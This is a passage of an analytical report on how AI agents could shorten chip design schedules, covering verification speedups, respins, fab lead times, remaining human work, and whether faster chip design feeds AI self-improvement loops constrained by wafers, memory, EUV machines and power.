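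The share p has to be measured on the critical path, the chain of tasks that sets the finish date because each must wait for the one before. Three engineers who spend the same month writing tests use three engineer-months but only one month of the schedule. By a rough estimate from the 2024 Wilson figures, about 20 of the 26 engineers on an average project do verification. Using that share of engineers, 77%, as p would turn a tenfold speedup of the task into a total speedup of 3.25, far above the 1.37 in the worked schedule.

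Burke (2026), in *Can Cadence Shorten Chip Design Timelines with ChipStack AI?*, reports two early results for Cadence's ChipStack agent. Altera needed about ten times less verification effort, which shows a lower cost but not an earlier delivery date, because effort is not the same as elapsed time. Tenstorrent verified three critical blocks up to four times as fast, which brings tape-out forward only if those blocks were holding up the rest of the chip.

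Speeding up one task can also make another task the bottleneck. Suppose six months of layout work run alongside the 10.8 months of verification, and tape-out needs both. At first, verification sets the date. Once verification runs 1.8 times as fast, it also takes six months, and speeding it up further doesn't bring the date forward. Faster verification can therefore save at most 4.8 months, for a total speedup of 1.15.

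Wang points out that work can also finish early and then wait for a mandatory review or a slot on a shared tool. If agents produce designs faster than the simulators can test them, the queue just gets longer.

### How much the factory matters

Published manufacturing times vary, partly because some include packaging. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) gives three to four months for making the wafers, but elsewhere gives 8 to 12 weeks from tape-out to the first chips. Wang cites a 2021 estimate from the Semiconductor Industry Association of 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years* gives four to six months for manufacture and packaging combined. The worked schedule uses five months, the middle of that range.

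The exact figure makes little difference to the speedup:

| Assumption changed | Months now | Verification ten times faster | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 26.3 | 1.37 |
| Manufacture takes 3 months | 34 | 24.3 | 1.40 |
| Manufacture takes 6 months | 37 | 27.3 | 1.36 |
| Production ramp takes 3 months | 30 | 20.3 | 1.48 |
| Verification is half the time to tape-out | 36 | 27.9 | 1.29 |

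The length of the ramp and verification's share matter more. With a three-month ramp, the project would end 12 months after tape-out. Futurum Group's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* gives about a year from tape-out to commercial yield on advanced processes, so the shorter ramp is plausible for a company that counts a chip as delivered when it reaches commercial yield. Mature processes used to take three to six months.

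Manufacturing may be getting slower. *From Latency to Reaction* (2025), published by SEMI, the chip industry's equipment and materials association, reports that the time a wafer spends in the factory has grown by 14.8% a year since 2020, which would nearly double it in five years. That rate looks too high for advanced processors, though. It would raise the 2021 estimate of 14 to 20 weeks to 24 to 35 weeks by 2025, but *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives a typical time of 120 days, or about 17 weeks.

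Rapidus, a new Japanese contract manufacturer, aims to cut those 120 days to 50, and to 15 for urgent orders. Saving 70 days would shorten the worked schedule about as much as making verification 1.3 times as fast. According to an article on the engineering site EmbeddedRelated, wafers spend most of their time in the factory waiting. Cuts this large are therefore conceivable. Other factories already let customers pay to skip the queue with priority batches called hot lots, but according to Culpium, these carry large premiums and aren't guaranteed.

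A factory booking can also cancel out time saved in design. According to Culpium, TSMC's customers have to commit to capacity about six months before manufacturing starts. A team that unexpectedly finishes its design nine months early may have to wait for its slot.

### When finding more bugs beats finding them faster

The worked schedule assumes that the first version of the chip is good enough to sell, which happened on only 5% of projects in the 2026 survey. Siemens reports that the overwhelming majority needed multiple spins, meaning manufactured versions. If every extra spin takes the same time, then

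expected delay = expected number of extra spins × (repair time + manufacturing time)

Suppose a project needs 1.5 extra spins on average, and each adds two months of repair and five of manufacturing. The expected delay is 1.5 × 7 = 10.5 months, which raises the project's total time from 36 to 46.5 months. Verification that is ten times faster but finds the same bugs still saves 9.7 months, but from a longer project, so the overall speedup drops from 1.37 to 1.26.

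A tool that finds more bugs before tape-out saves seven months for each respin it prevents. It saves more time than a tool that only works faster when

respins prevented × 7 > 10.8 × (1 − 1/s)

A tool that prevents respins has to prevent at least 0.77 per project to save as much time as a tool that doubles the speed of verification. To match a tenfold speedup, it has to prevent 1.39, which is nearly all of them. But if six months of layout run alongside verification, no speedup can save more than 4.8 months, and preventing 0.69 respins saves more time than instant verification would.

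Only about half of respins come from functional bugs, so finding every such bug would prevent at most 0.75 respins in this example and save 5.3 months. Doubling the speed of verification would save slightly more, but no verification speedup could save as much if layout ran alongside it. The real saving from finding the bugs would probably be lower, since a respin can fix several problems at once and the company might still need it for the others.

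Not every respin adds seven months. Wong and colleagues distinguish minor steppings, such as A0 to A1, from major ones, such as A0 to B0. A minor stepping typically changes only the metal wiring and needs little new verification, while a major one usually needs a full set of masks and a new round of coverage closure. Engineers can also keep testing the old version while the factory makes the new one, so part of the delay overlaps with work they would have done anyway.

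By the same arithmetic, a tool that makes verification ten times faster does not get the chip delivered any earlier if it misses enough bugs to cause 1.4 more respins. The company also has to pay for the extra masks.

Some managers already put more weight on avoiding respins. *Re-Spins Get You Fired, Says Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan* (Nenni, 2026) quotes Tan telling investors that Intel's chips must go into production at A0, and that designers who need more than a B0 will lose their jobs. Engineers under that rule would have good reason to use any time AI saves to run more tests, even if tape-out came no earlier.

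### Overlapping generations

Companies start designing the next chip long before the current one ships, so the time between chips can be much shorter than the time each chip takes. At a steady pace,

chips in progress = time per chip ÷ time between chips

A company that takes 36 months per chip and releases one every 12 months has three teams, each working on a different chip. If AI cuts the time per chip to 26.3 months, the company could keep all three teams busy and release a chip every 8.8 months. Or it could keep its yearly schedule and start each design almost ten months later, with newer information about the AI models the chip will run, so that the chip would suit customers better.

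A company can also release chips more often without developing each one faster, by running more teams in parallel. NVIDIA used to introduce a new GPU architecture about every two years. TweakTown's *NVIDIA will now release new GPU architecture every year* reports that the company announced a "one-year rhythm" in 2024, before AI agents could do much chip design.

Meta (2026) reports that reusing modular parts across its chips lets it release a new accelerator every six months or less, compared with one to two years for the industry. Techzine's *Meta shifts to AI inference with its future chips* describes four generations in under two years, some already in production and others due to reach data centres in 2026 and 2027. Each chip may have taken longer than six months to develop, because four chips that each took two years could appear six months apart if Meta started them six months apart.

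### Spending the gain on a larger chip

A team that can verify a chip faster may choose to build a more ambitious one. Burke says ChipStack's customers could keep a typical 12-month design schedule and increase the chip's scope and test coverage. *The Novelty Bottleneck* makes the same point with Gustafson's law, which, unlike Amdahl's, describes how much more work fits into a fixed time. In the worked schedule, a team that kept all 10.8 months for verification could do ten times as much of it. That wouldn't be enough to verify a chip ten times as large to the same standard, because the number of possible states grows much faster than the size of the design.

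Competition pushes companies towards larger chips anyway. Wong and colleagues put the growth in chip complexity at about 50% a year and the growth in design productivity at about 20%. If those rates continued and teams stayed the same size, design work would take 25% longer each year (1.5 ÷ 1.2). In the worked schedule, making verification ten times faster makes the work before tape-out 2.17 times faster. After about three and a half years of growing complexity, that work would again take as long as it does now, though the chips would be far more capable.

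Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of participants in the 2026 survey used AI in verification beyond pilot projects, and that the most common benefits were higher productivity and faster debugging. Yet most projects were late. Companies may have used the gains to take on larger designs, or the faster tasks may not have been on the critical path. The gains may also have been small, since only 9.0% described AI as broadly integrated across verification and the survey counted older machine-learning methods as AI. Lateness is also a poor measure of speed, because a company that expects AI to help may set an earlier deadline, miss it and still finish sooner than it would have without AI.

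## Work that still needs people

People still do part of the work at every stage from specification to bring-up. Some tasks need judgement, such as deciding what an ambiguous specification means, and others need manual work, such as soldering. Some need a person with authority, because someone has to accept the cost of a failed tape-out. The rest need permission, because designs and factory data are confidential and EDA tools require licences. A better model could take over much of the judgement, but it can't do the manual work or obtain the permissions by itself.

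### Deciding what the specification means

Suppose the specification requires only that the eight-slot queue not accept a number when full. This leaves open whether the memory controller may put a number into a full queue during the same cycle that the matrix unit takes one out. If it may not, the queue wastes a cycle each time it fills up. If it may, the "full" signal depends on what the matrix unit does in that cycle, which makes the timing harder to meet. A model can list both readings, but the choice depends on how often the queue will fill, how much timing margin the layout has and what the memory controller's designers have already assumed.

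Experienced engineers typically write the architecture specification, according to *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (Xu, Li and Schlichtmann, 2026), a paper for the Design Automation Conference (DAC). Even a minor error in the specification gets harder and more expensive to diagnose at each later step. Xu, Li and Schlichtmann expect language models to help by clarifying the text and checking it for consistency.

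CorrectBench automates the judgement of whether a failed check means that the design or the test is wrong. It generates many imperfect designs from the same specification and runs the testbench on all of them. If most of the designs fail the testbench, the testbench is probably at fault, and CorrectBench revises it. CorrectBench passed 70% of its tasks, compared with 52% for an earlier system without this step.

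The same method could expose an ambiguous sentence. If six of ten drafts of the queue refuse the extra number and four accept it, someone should ask the architect which behavior is intended. But the method often fails when the model nearly always picks the same reading. If each draft independently has a 95% chance of choosing "refuse", all ten will choose it about 60% of the time, and comparing them won't reveal the ambiguity.

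A case study from the chip designer Arm shows how much expert work can remain. Kumar (2026), in *Why Your LLM-Generated Testbench Compiles But Doesn't Verify*, had a commercial language model write a testbench of about 25 files for a bridge between two on-chip buses. An automatic repair loop fixed all 37 compile errors, but 80% of the functional failures remained. On one bus, data should arrive one cycle after its address, but the testbench always sent both together. Experts had to rewrite eight files completely. The corrected testbench then found a real bug within 30 random transactions. The bridge cleared a signal one cycle late and sent an extra transfer to an old address.

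Kumar concludes that the remedy is a more formal specification rather than a bigger model. For example, a field could state that data follows the address by one cycle, so the model would not have to infer the timing. Later results are partial evidence against this. In DVBench, published eight months after Kumar's article, nearly all of the best agent's testbenches accepted the correct design, which they probably would not have done if they had the wrong bus timing. Newer models seem to make fewer of these mistakes with ordinary specifications, although the same agent still planned its tests poorly. Someone also has to fill in the formal fields, so some of the judgement is still needed, but at an earlier stage.

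### Deciding when to stop testing

Engineers can always add more tests, so someone has to decide that the remaining risk is acceptable. In iTnews Asia's *Agentic AI tackles RTL verification's productivity gap*, Harry Foster of Siemens argues that deciding when results are "good enough" is "rarely binary". The decision often rests on incomplete specifications and unstated assumptions. Foster considers full autonomy in RTL verification neither realistic nor desirable, and wants engineers to approve every decision about what to test and when to stop. Siemens sells agents designed around such approvals, so it has a commercial interest in his argument.

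Engineers without a tool to sell describe similar limits. *What AI tools actually change about verification* (2026), from the practitioner's blog Silicon Talks DV, says that AI is useful for narrower tasks but isn't closing coverage or replacing verification engineers to the extent that headlines suggest. *Trust in Verification with AI* (Murphy, 2026) reports that several speakers at DVCon, a conference for verification engineers, recommended splitting an agent's work into steps that a person can easily check. For example, an agent turns one section of the specification into high-level test scenarios, and an engineer compares the two before software generates the detailed tests. Murphy also reports evidence from a DVCon panel that repeated corrections can bring the output up to an engineer's standard, and that fewer are needed over time, but gives no figures.

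Proofs can replace some of this judgement. The DVCon U.S. (2026) programme includes a workshop on a LUBIS EDA tool that generates a complete set of assertions from a model of the design written in SystemC, a language based on C++. LUBIS says people then don't need to review the assertions. People still have to check that the model does what the customer wants, but it is usually shorter and easier to read than hundreds of assertions.

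When an agent rewrites a trusted design, as with AMD's blocks, software can compare the two versions, so people have little left to judge. Using a rewritten netlist as their example, Liu and colleagues explain that the tool or engineer receiving an agent's work has to check it, because the agent's own report of success isn't enough. An equivalence checker can do this for a netlist, but no comparable tool can decide whether a test plan for a new matrix unit is complete.

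People still have to decide how an AI accelerator should handle resets, memory delays and power-saving modes. Existing software defines the right answers for much of the chip's arithmetic, as it did in AIChipBench, but it doesn't cover these behaviors.

The standard for first versions of chips may also be falling. The abstract of a DVCon keynote by Stuart Oberman, who works on GPU hardware at NVIDIA, describes first-silicon success as approaching "statistical impossibility". If managers expect a second version anyway, they may send the first to the factory once it is good enough to boot and debug, which is an easier decision than whether it is good enough to sell.

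### How long checking takes

An agent saves time only if checking and correcting its work takes less time than doing the work by hand. Companies seldom publish review time separately. Li's team spent 100 hours checking firmware on physical boards, or about 16 minutes for each combination of task, board and notes. Those programs were small, and the checkers mostly had to see whether a sensor or display worked. In Project Speedrun, cleanup took 9% of the quoted layout time.

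Nobody seems to have timed the review of a full testbench, but Kumar's case allows a rough estimate. The middle of the ranges given earlier for a similar bridge's testbench is 70 hours of work and 5,500 lines. If the eight bad files out of 25 were of average difficulty, rewriting them would take about 22 hours. Reading all the code at 300 lines an hour, a common rule of thumb for reviewing software, would take another 18. The total is about 40 hours, so the engineers would save about 30, minus the time spent finding out why the simulation hung.

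Foster warns that AI working outside the established tools, for instance by reading log files or generating scripts, can increase the amount of review needed. When an agent works through those tools, the coverage and assertion checks that engineers already trust can test its output automatically.

The most experienced engineers also have to do the reviewing. Suppose a team has four senior engineers who can each spend 20 hours a week on reviews. At 18 hours per testbench, they can review about four a week, however many the agents write. Using agents therefore relieves a shortage of test writers but may leave too few people qualified to review the tests.

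The iTnews Asia article describes such a shortage across East and Southeast Asia. Public analyses have estimated that China is short hundreds of thousands of semiconductor workers. Malaysia aims to train 60,000 engineers, and Vietnam at least 50,000 workers with degrees by 2030. These numbers also cover fields such as packaging and manufacturing, so they don't measure the shortage of verification engineers. In Siemens' post on the 2026 survey, Foster doubts that a shortage of verification engineers fully explains why so few first versions succeed.

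Engineers may spend less time on review as they gain confidence in the tools. In Semiconductor Engineering's *The evolving role of AI in verification*, one participant recalls a colleague who built a circuit from separate components because the team didn't trust an FPGA, which nobody does now. The participant thinks AI is still at that early stage, when "somebody really smart has to look at the output". The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an agent can do well on ten blocks and still misread the specification of the eleventh, whereas an FPGA behaves the same way each time, so a few years of good results are strong evidence about the next design.

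### Working with the hardware

People still have to place probes, plug in cables, and replace or rewire parts during bring-up. LoopHIL's agents, for example, could operate their instruments only because people had connected them. For a new accelerator, someone also has to mount a heavy cooling system before the chip can run at full power.

Machines have done parts of this work for decades. Flying-probe testers move needles across a board to measure connections. Boundary scan, a standard from 1990, lets a tester check the wiring between chips through a few pins, without touching each connection. Engineers can also fit relays that switch power, reset and measuring points on command, so an agent can try many configurations overnight.

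These methods work best for steps that someone planned in advance. If a designer included a relay, it can disconnect a power supply, but it can't replace a 47,000-ohm resistor with a 4,700-ohm one. A robot could, but it would have to find the resistor, avoid the parts around it, heat the solder and check the result, often for a repair that nobody will need again. Probing the fastest signals is hard for both people and robots because the probe changes the signal. Designers can build measuring circuits into the chip instead.

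Manual work takes up little of the schedule now, but its share would grow if everything else got faster. Suppose bring-up takes 85 working days and includes 20 manual jobs that each take half a day, including the wait for a technician. The manual jobs take 10 days in total. If agents did the other 75 days of work ten times as fast, bring-up would take 17.5 days, and manual jobs would take up more than half of that time. A company could shorten the waits by preparing several boards with different parts, or by having technicians work in shifts.

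### Accepting the cost of a failure

Before tape-out, someone in the company has to accept the risk that a missed bug will require a new set of masks and lose the company months of sales. Murphy writes that verification engineers remain accountable even as companies push them to use more AI, and that a missed bug could end careers. Intel's chief executive has told investors much the same.

Vendors advertise agents for sign-off, which can mean either the final checks on a design or the decision to manufacture it. According to Design & Reuse's *Real Intent Launches Riven Sign-Off AI Agent for 10X Faster Sign-Off*, Real Intent now sells an agent that it says makes sign-off ten times faster. Siemens ran a DVCon tutorial on agents for RTL sign-off, including debugging with "minimal human intervention". Faster checks are compatible with Foster's view that an engineer should keep the authority to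 sign off.

A company could technically let an agent make the decision, but it would still bear the loss if the tool missed a bug, because software licences usually limit the vendor's liability. A vendor that offered to pay for respins would make delegation easier, and the offer would be better evidence of quality than any advertised speed-up. The two sides would have to agree on which respins were the tool's fault.

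Competition may lead companies to delegate before then. Murphy worries that a rival with "a bigger risk appetite and a little luck" could get ahead by checking less. Suppose the final human review takes two weeks and a respin adds seven months, as in the earlier worked example. The review saves time on average if it prevents a respin on at least one project in 14. At that rate, a company that skips it will still finish two weeks sooner on the other 13, so its managers could easily conclude that the review was a waste of time.

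If agents improve until the review prevents fewer respins than that, skipping it would be reasonable if only speed mattered. The company might still keep the review to avoid paying for new masks, or because a customer demands a named person to be responsible.

### Getting access to designs, data and tools

An agent can't verify a design it isn't allowed to read. RTL is among a chip company's most valuable secrets, and it often includes blocks licensed from other firms. For layout, an agent also needs the factory's process design kit, which contains manufacturing rules and transistor models. Factories provide kits for advanced processes under confidentiality agreements, so a customer may need the factory's consent before sending one to an outside AI service. The few public kits are for old processes, such as SkyWater's 130-nanometre one.

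In the 2026 Wilson survey, the main barriers to using AI in verification were integration with existing tools, the availability and quality of data, and trust, but not cost, according to Verification Academy. These answers mix legal and technical obstacles. For example, data may be unavailable because a contract forbids its use or because nobody kept the old test results. The abstract of *AI Agents in Production With Chip Teams* (Hegde, 2026), from the Verification Futures conference, also lists infrastructure constraints, reliability and user trust as problems. Hegde leads Cadence's work on ChipStack, so a company that sells such agents is admitting these problems.

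Secrecy also affects how well models perform. Xu, Li and Schlichtmann point out that public collections of hardware code are smaller and more fragmented than those for software, and often lack specifications matched to the code. A company could train a model on its own past projects, but might have to keep that model from competitors and even some suppliers.

Agents also need licences for the EDA tools. Downing (2026) writes in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that the agents from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens "all answer to older tools". A licence often allows only one simulation at a time. If a block has 1,000 tests of 10 minutes each and the company has 100 such licences, one full run takes 100 minutes. If ten agents each request a full run after a change, the last run finishes almost 17 hours later. More licences would solve this, as would agents that rerun only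 the tests affected by a change.

Engineers usually have to make several vendors' tools work together. Siemens' *Self verifying EDA AI agents* (2026) describes a typical production workflow that spans dozens of specialised systems with different data formats. The company's Fuse agent, launched in March 2026, coordinates tools from RTL to circuit boards through a common interface. The standards body Accellera is developing a shared format for checks on signals that cross between clocks, so that engineers can combine results from different vendors' tools. Such standards solve the technical problem, but each vendor still decides what its licences allow.

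Companies can keep their designs confidential by running an open model on their own computers, though the open model may be less capable, as it was in the firmware control tasks. They can also protect their designs by contract. AMD gave OpenAI's models access to important blocks of its flagship GPU, which suggests that companies will negotiate access to even very sensitive designs when they expect a large gain. OpenAI had less to negotiate on Jalapeño because it owned both the model and the design, although Broadcom still owned its blocks and the factory still owned its data.

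### Which of these is most likely to delay a chip

Of the work that still needs people, judgement is the most likely to hold up a project in 2026. Every new block needs it, few people can provide it, and it comes before tape-out, when a delay often postpones everything that follows. Agents that write more tests also give people more tests to review.

Permission comes second because a project can continue at its old speed even if the lack of permission prevents the company from using agents at all. Much of the work of getting permission is also done only once, since a contract or a secure computer system can serve several chips. For a start-up with a new factory and no existing licences, permission could easily come first.

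Manual work comes third. It is on the critical path after the first chips arrive, but it takes weeks in a project that takes years, and a company can hire technicians more easily than experienced chip architects.

Authority comes last because the decision itself takes only hours or days. Most of the wait beforehand is for evidence, which is a matter of judgement. Authority is also the easiest to give up, since a manager can choose to trust the agent.

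This order could change within a few years. Better models help most with judgement, as the progress between Kumar's testbench and DVBench suggests, but they do little to shorten a negotiation with a factory or a wait for a technician.

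## From faster design to more computing power

Even if agents bring new accelerators to market sooner, the gain in computing power also depends on how many chips the factories can make and how well software uses them. AI progress speeds itself up only if better chips make AI sufficiently better at improving the next generation.

### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes three ways AI could improve itself. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, data and ways to use a trained model. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, which makes the lithography machines that print circuit patterns on wafers. The same factories then produce better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots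 build and run more factories and mine the raw materials.

| Loop | Main delay | Estimated chance that it accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% |
| Chip technology | Months to bring new technology into factories, then many months to make the chips | 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% |

These chances are rough. They assume that AI has already automated all the relevant work, and they leave out regulation and conflict.

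The condition for acceleration comes from Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* They count how many times output doubles when the total input so far doubles, and call this number r:

output = a × (total input)^r

where a is a constant. In their example, 200 units of input produce 20 units of output. The system reinvests a tenth of the output, so its input grows by 2 units, or 1%. Once input has reached 400, the result depends on r:

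- If r is 1, output is 40, the system reinvests 4, and input again grows by 1%.
- If r is 2, output is 80, the system reinvests 8, and input grows by 2%, so the next doubling takes about half as long.
- If r is ½, output is 28, the system reinvests 2.8, and growth slows to 0.7%.

Progress therefore accelerates only while r is above 1, and r must eventually fall below 1 as a technology nears its physical limits. A high r doesn't make the first doubling quick, though. If the loop includes a year's wait for new chips, progress can accelerate and still be slow for a long time.

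### Returns to chip research

Davidson and colleagues base their estimate for the chip technology loop on recent hardware research, where each doubling of all inputs, including equipment, has come with about five doublings of the computation that a dollar buys. This makes r about 5. AI would supply only the thinking, which they take to be 60% of the inputs, so they lower r to 3. Better hardware lets developers train a more capable model as well as run more copies of it, which roughly doubles r to 6. They then reduce r to about 4 because the easiest improvements come first. It may be lower still, since some experts think current chip technology is close to its limits, but Davidson and colleagues expect it to stay comfortably above 1.

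The 60% step is the easiest to dispute. Multiplying 5 by 0.6 assumes that extra thinking can always make up for some of the missing experiments. But process researchers test their ideas on real wafers, which take months to make. If every idea needs its own wafers, a million more AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that such bottlenecks would weaken all three loops, which may be why they give this loop only a 65% chance despite an r of 4.

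The estimate also combines chip design, which determines the circuits on a chip, with process research, which finds ways to make smaller transistors and better factory equipment. Forethought notes that design has the shorter delay. A factory can often start making a new design at once, but an improved lithography machine can't print anything until ASML builds it and a factory installs it.

Verification and bring-up are part of chip design. They help a company finish a chip but don't shrink its transistors, so the r of 4 for all hardware research is too high for them alone. Suppose design makes up 40% of the thinking in hardware research, and verification makes up half of design. Doubling only the verification work would then give an r of about 4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is too low for acceleration. These shares are invented, but they illustrate why a feedback loop that runs through verification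 alone is likely to be weak. AI would also have to improve chip architecture and manufacturing processes to get close to the full 4.

### Chips, performance and utilisation

The effect of each AI tool is easier to see if computing power is split into three terms:

useful computing power = number of chips × performance per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak performance that real programs achieve. For example, if 100,000 chips can each do 10^15 operations a second and run at 40% utilisation, together they do 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second. Raising utilisation to 50% adds as much computing power as 25,000 more chips at 40%.

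| AI tool | Term it mainly affects | How |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and debugging agents | Performance per chip | Better designs arrive sooner, or include more |
| Circuit optimisation | Performance per chip, or number of chips | Smaller circuits leave room for more computing, or more chips fit on a wafer |
| Board layout, firmware and bring-up | Number of chips in use | Finished chips start work sooner |
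| Kernel writing | Utilisation | Programs waste less of each chip's time |
| Fault-finding in manufactured chips | Utilisation | Fewer wrong results and failed training runs |

The best-supported gains so far are in utilisation, from work such as Meta's AI-written kernels. These gains require no manufacturing and can be made on chips already in data centres. But they are limited because utilisation can't exceed 100%, so a company that starts at 40% can improve by at most a factor of 2.5. Performance per chip and the number of chips have much more room to grow.

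### What nine months are worth

Suppose the performance of new chips doubles every two years, and AI lets a company deploy every new chip nine months earlier. This is close to the saving from tenfold faster verification in the worked schedule for a 36-month project. At any given date, the company's newest chip is then better by a factor of

2^(9/24) ≈ 1.3

The company gets this gain once. Performance still grows by 41% a year, as it did before, because every generation has moved forward by the same nine months. Growth speeds up only if the time between generations gets shorter or each generation brings a larger improvement. The table compares four cases, treating the improvement as smooth rather than stepwise:

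| Case | Performance after ten years (start = 1) | Growth in the tenth year |
|---|---|---|
| A doubling every 24 months | 32 | 41% |
| The same, but every chip nine months earlier | 41 | 41% |
| A doubling every 15 months | 256 | 74% |
| A doubling after 24 months, with each later one taking 10% less time | 96 | 87% |

In the third case, growth rises once and then stays at 74%. It keeps rising only in the fourth case, which would eventually overtake the third if the pattern continued.

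Better verification could help a company release chips every 15 months, but each chip might not be twice as fast as the last. Much of the improvement comes from new manufacturing processes and new memory, which are developed on separate schedules. If those schedules determined how quickly chips improved, a chip released after 15 months would be only 1.54 times as fast as its predecessor, and annual growth would be back at 41%.

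The factor of 1.3 also applies only to new chips. Most of a company's computing power may come from older ones, so its total rises by less at first. And the company still has to get the new chips made, which for Jalapeño will mostly happen late in 2027.

### What limits the number of chips

An accelerator needs logic wafers, packaging, memory and electricity, so the scarcest of them sets the limit:

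chips per year = the smallest number that any one of these inputs allows

A better design can reduce how much of an input each chip needs. Smaller circuits, for example, let a factory cut more chips from each wafer, but that doesn't raise output if memory is the scarcest input.

#### Wafers

Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, estimated in a March 2026 interview that one gigawatt of NVIDIA's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre process, 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and 170,000 memory wafers. According to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026), TSMC could make 160,000 to 175,000 3-nanometre wafers a month in the second quarter. At that rate, it could supply 35 to 38 gigawatts of Rubin chips a year if it made nothing else on those lines, but it also uses them to make phone processors, CPUs and other companies' accelerators.

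TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in June that "customer demand has outstripped what we can supply" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that wafers were still in short supply in September. NVIDIA and Apple had most of the advanced capacity, but Amazon's chip unit had recently gained some 3-nanometre capacity as it taped out more AI chips. Designing chips faster may therefore win a company a larger share of the wafers without increasing the total supply.

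Total manufacturing capacity is growing too. TSMC is targeting a monthly capacity of 100,000 wafers for its newer 2-nanometre process (TechNode, *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers*, 2026). It expects annual capacity for that process to more than double in 2027, according to 张's account of the company's October results call (*台积电法说会*, 2026). TSMC has nearly 20 factories under construction and is converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work.

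#### Packaging and memory

Accelerators also need advanced packaging, such as TSMC's CoWoS, to connect the processor to the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supply it with data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon used nearly all of TSMC's packaging output.

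That shortage has eased. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites estimates by the market researcher TrendForce that CoWoS capacity will reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. The gap between supply and demand would shrink from about 20% to 10% over the year.

Memory then became the tighter limit. Epoch AI reports that all three large HBM suppliers are effectively sold out and expects the shortage to last through 2027, partly because new accelerators use more memory. NVIDIA's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice the H200's 141. If memory output doubles while each chip needs twice as much, the number of chips stays the same. Some of the gain in performance per chip therefore means that fewer chips can be made from the same memory supply.

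#### Lithography machines

The most advanced wafers and memory both depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML sells. By Patel's estimate, a gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about two million EUV passes, each of which exposes one layer of one wafer. A machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so

passes per machine per year = 75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000

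Two million passes a year therefore require about three and a half machines. Patel expects about 700 machines to be in use by the end of the decade, enough for 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else.

ASML (2026) said in July that it could make about 65 of its standard EUV machines in 2026. It planned to add 30% in 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring output to roughly 105 to 110 a year. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that by October ASML was considering a larger increase for 2028, because its planned output would not meet demand in 2027 or 2028.

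Upgrading existing machines can also add capacity. Patel estimates that 250 to 300 are already in use. If an upgrade let 300 machines expose 20% more wafers an hour, it would add as much capacity as 60 new machines, almost a year of ASML's output. AI that improved manufacturing in this way could increase chip production much sooner than AI that helped design a new machine.

#### Electricity

Power seems to be a smaller obstacle than chips in late 2026, though the evidence is thin. TSMC sent staff to check construction and power supply at American data centres, and 张 reports that the company was satisfied. TSMC benefits from optimism about AI, but it would also lose money if it built factories to make chips that customers lacked the power to run. Patel says power was the bottleneck in 2025 but has a shorter lead time than chips. A data centre takes less than a year to build, and a chip factory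 takes two to three years.

This could change if chip production grows as fast as Patel thinks possible. The world uses about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average, so adding 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year would raise demand by nearly 6% each time. Power would then limit computing more than chip supply would, and designers would gain most by raising performance per watt.

### The case for rapid growth in production

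People who expect production to grow quickly can point out that the scarce machines cost little compared with the computing they make possible. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of AI computing costs about $50 billion, while the three and a half EUV machines needed to make its chips cost $1.2 billion. AI companies could therefore pay far more for the machines with little effect on their total costs. According to Epoch AI, large customers have reportedly already offered to finance new production lines and EUV machines for the memory maker SK Hynix.

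Suppliers have responded faster than expected. In March, Patel forecast that ASML would make just over 100 EUV machines a year by 2030, even with very aggressive expansion. Four months later, ASML was looking into making about that many in 2028. TSMC has also brought forward the start of production at its second Arizona factory to the third quarter of 2027, and it plans to spend $60–64 billion on expansion and equipment in 2026. Analysts expect it to spend about $75 billion in 2027, according to 张.

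AI labour could later add to this. Forethought expects AI to automate the fastest parts of each loop first, and expects the resulting progress to shorten the slower parts. Robots that can build factories and more robots could also bring r to 1 just by multiplying, since doubling the number of robots would double the number they can build. Any improvement in the robots would then push r above 1, unless raw materials became much harder to extract.

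Computing power also has plenty of room to grow. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that chips could become about 100 times as energy-efficient with current technology, and about a million times as efficient with new kinds of chip. They also estimate that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold before it ran out of energy on Earth.

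### The case for slow growth

Most of this expansion won't produce chips before 2027 or 2028, which supports the view that physical lead times will dominate. The extra 3-nanometre factory that TSMC announced in October should start production in the first half of 2028. That is quicker than Patel's two to three years, but still too late to help with the current shortage.

Spending more can't shorten every delay. An EUV machine has four main parts, each with its own complex supply chain. The light source, for example, has to hit tiny droplets of tin with three precisely timed laser pulses. Patel says ASML's suppliers have not tried to expand on a large scale. Suppliers that remember earlier booms and busts also hesitate to build factories they may not need. Meanwhile, demand keeps rising. Yicai's *台积电季度净利润创新高* (2026) reports that Wei said the gap between supply and demand was still large and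 that he couldn't tell whether it would grow or shrink.

Diminishing returns affect the chip technology loop as well. If current technology can improve another 100-fold, it has between six and seven doublings left. These would take about 13 years at one doubling every two years, but less than seven if AI made each doubling take one year. The industry would then need a new kind of chip and might have to replace much of its factory equipment to make one.

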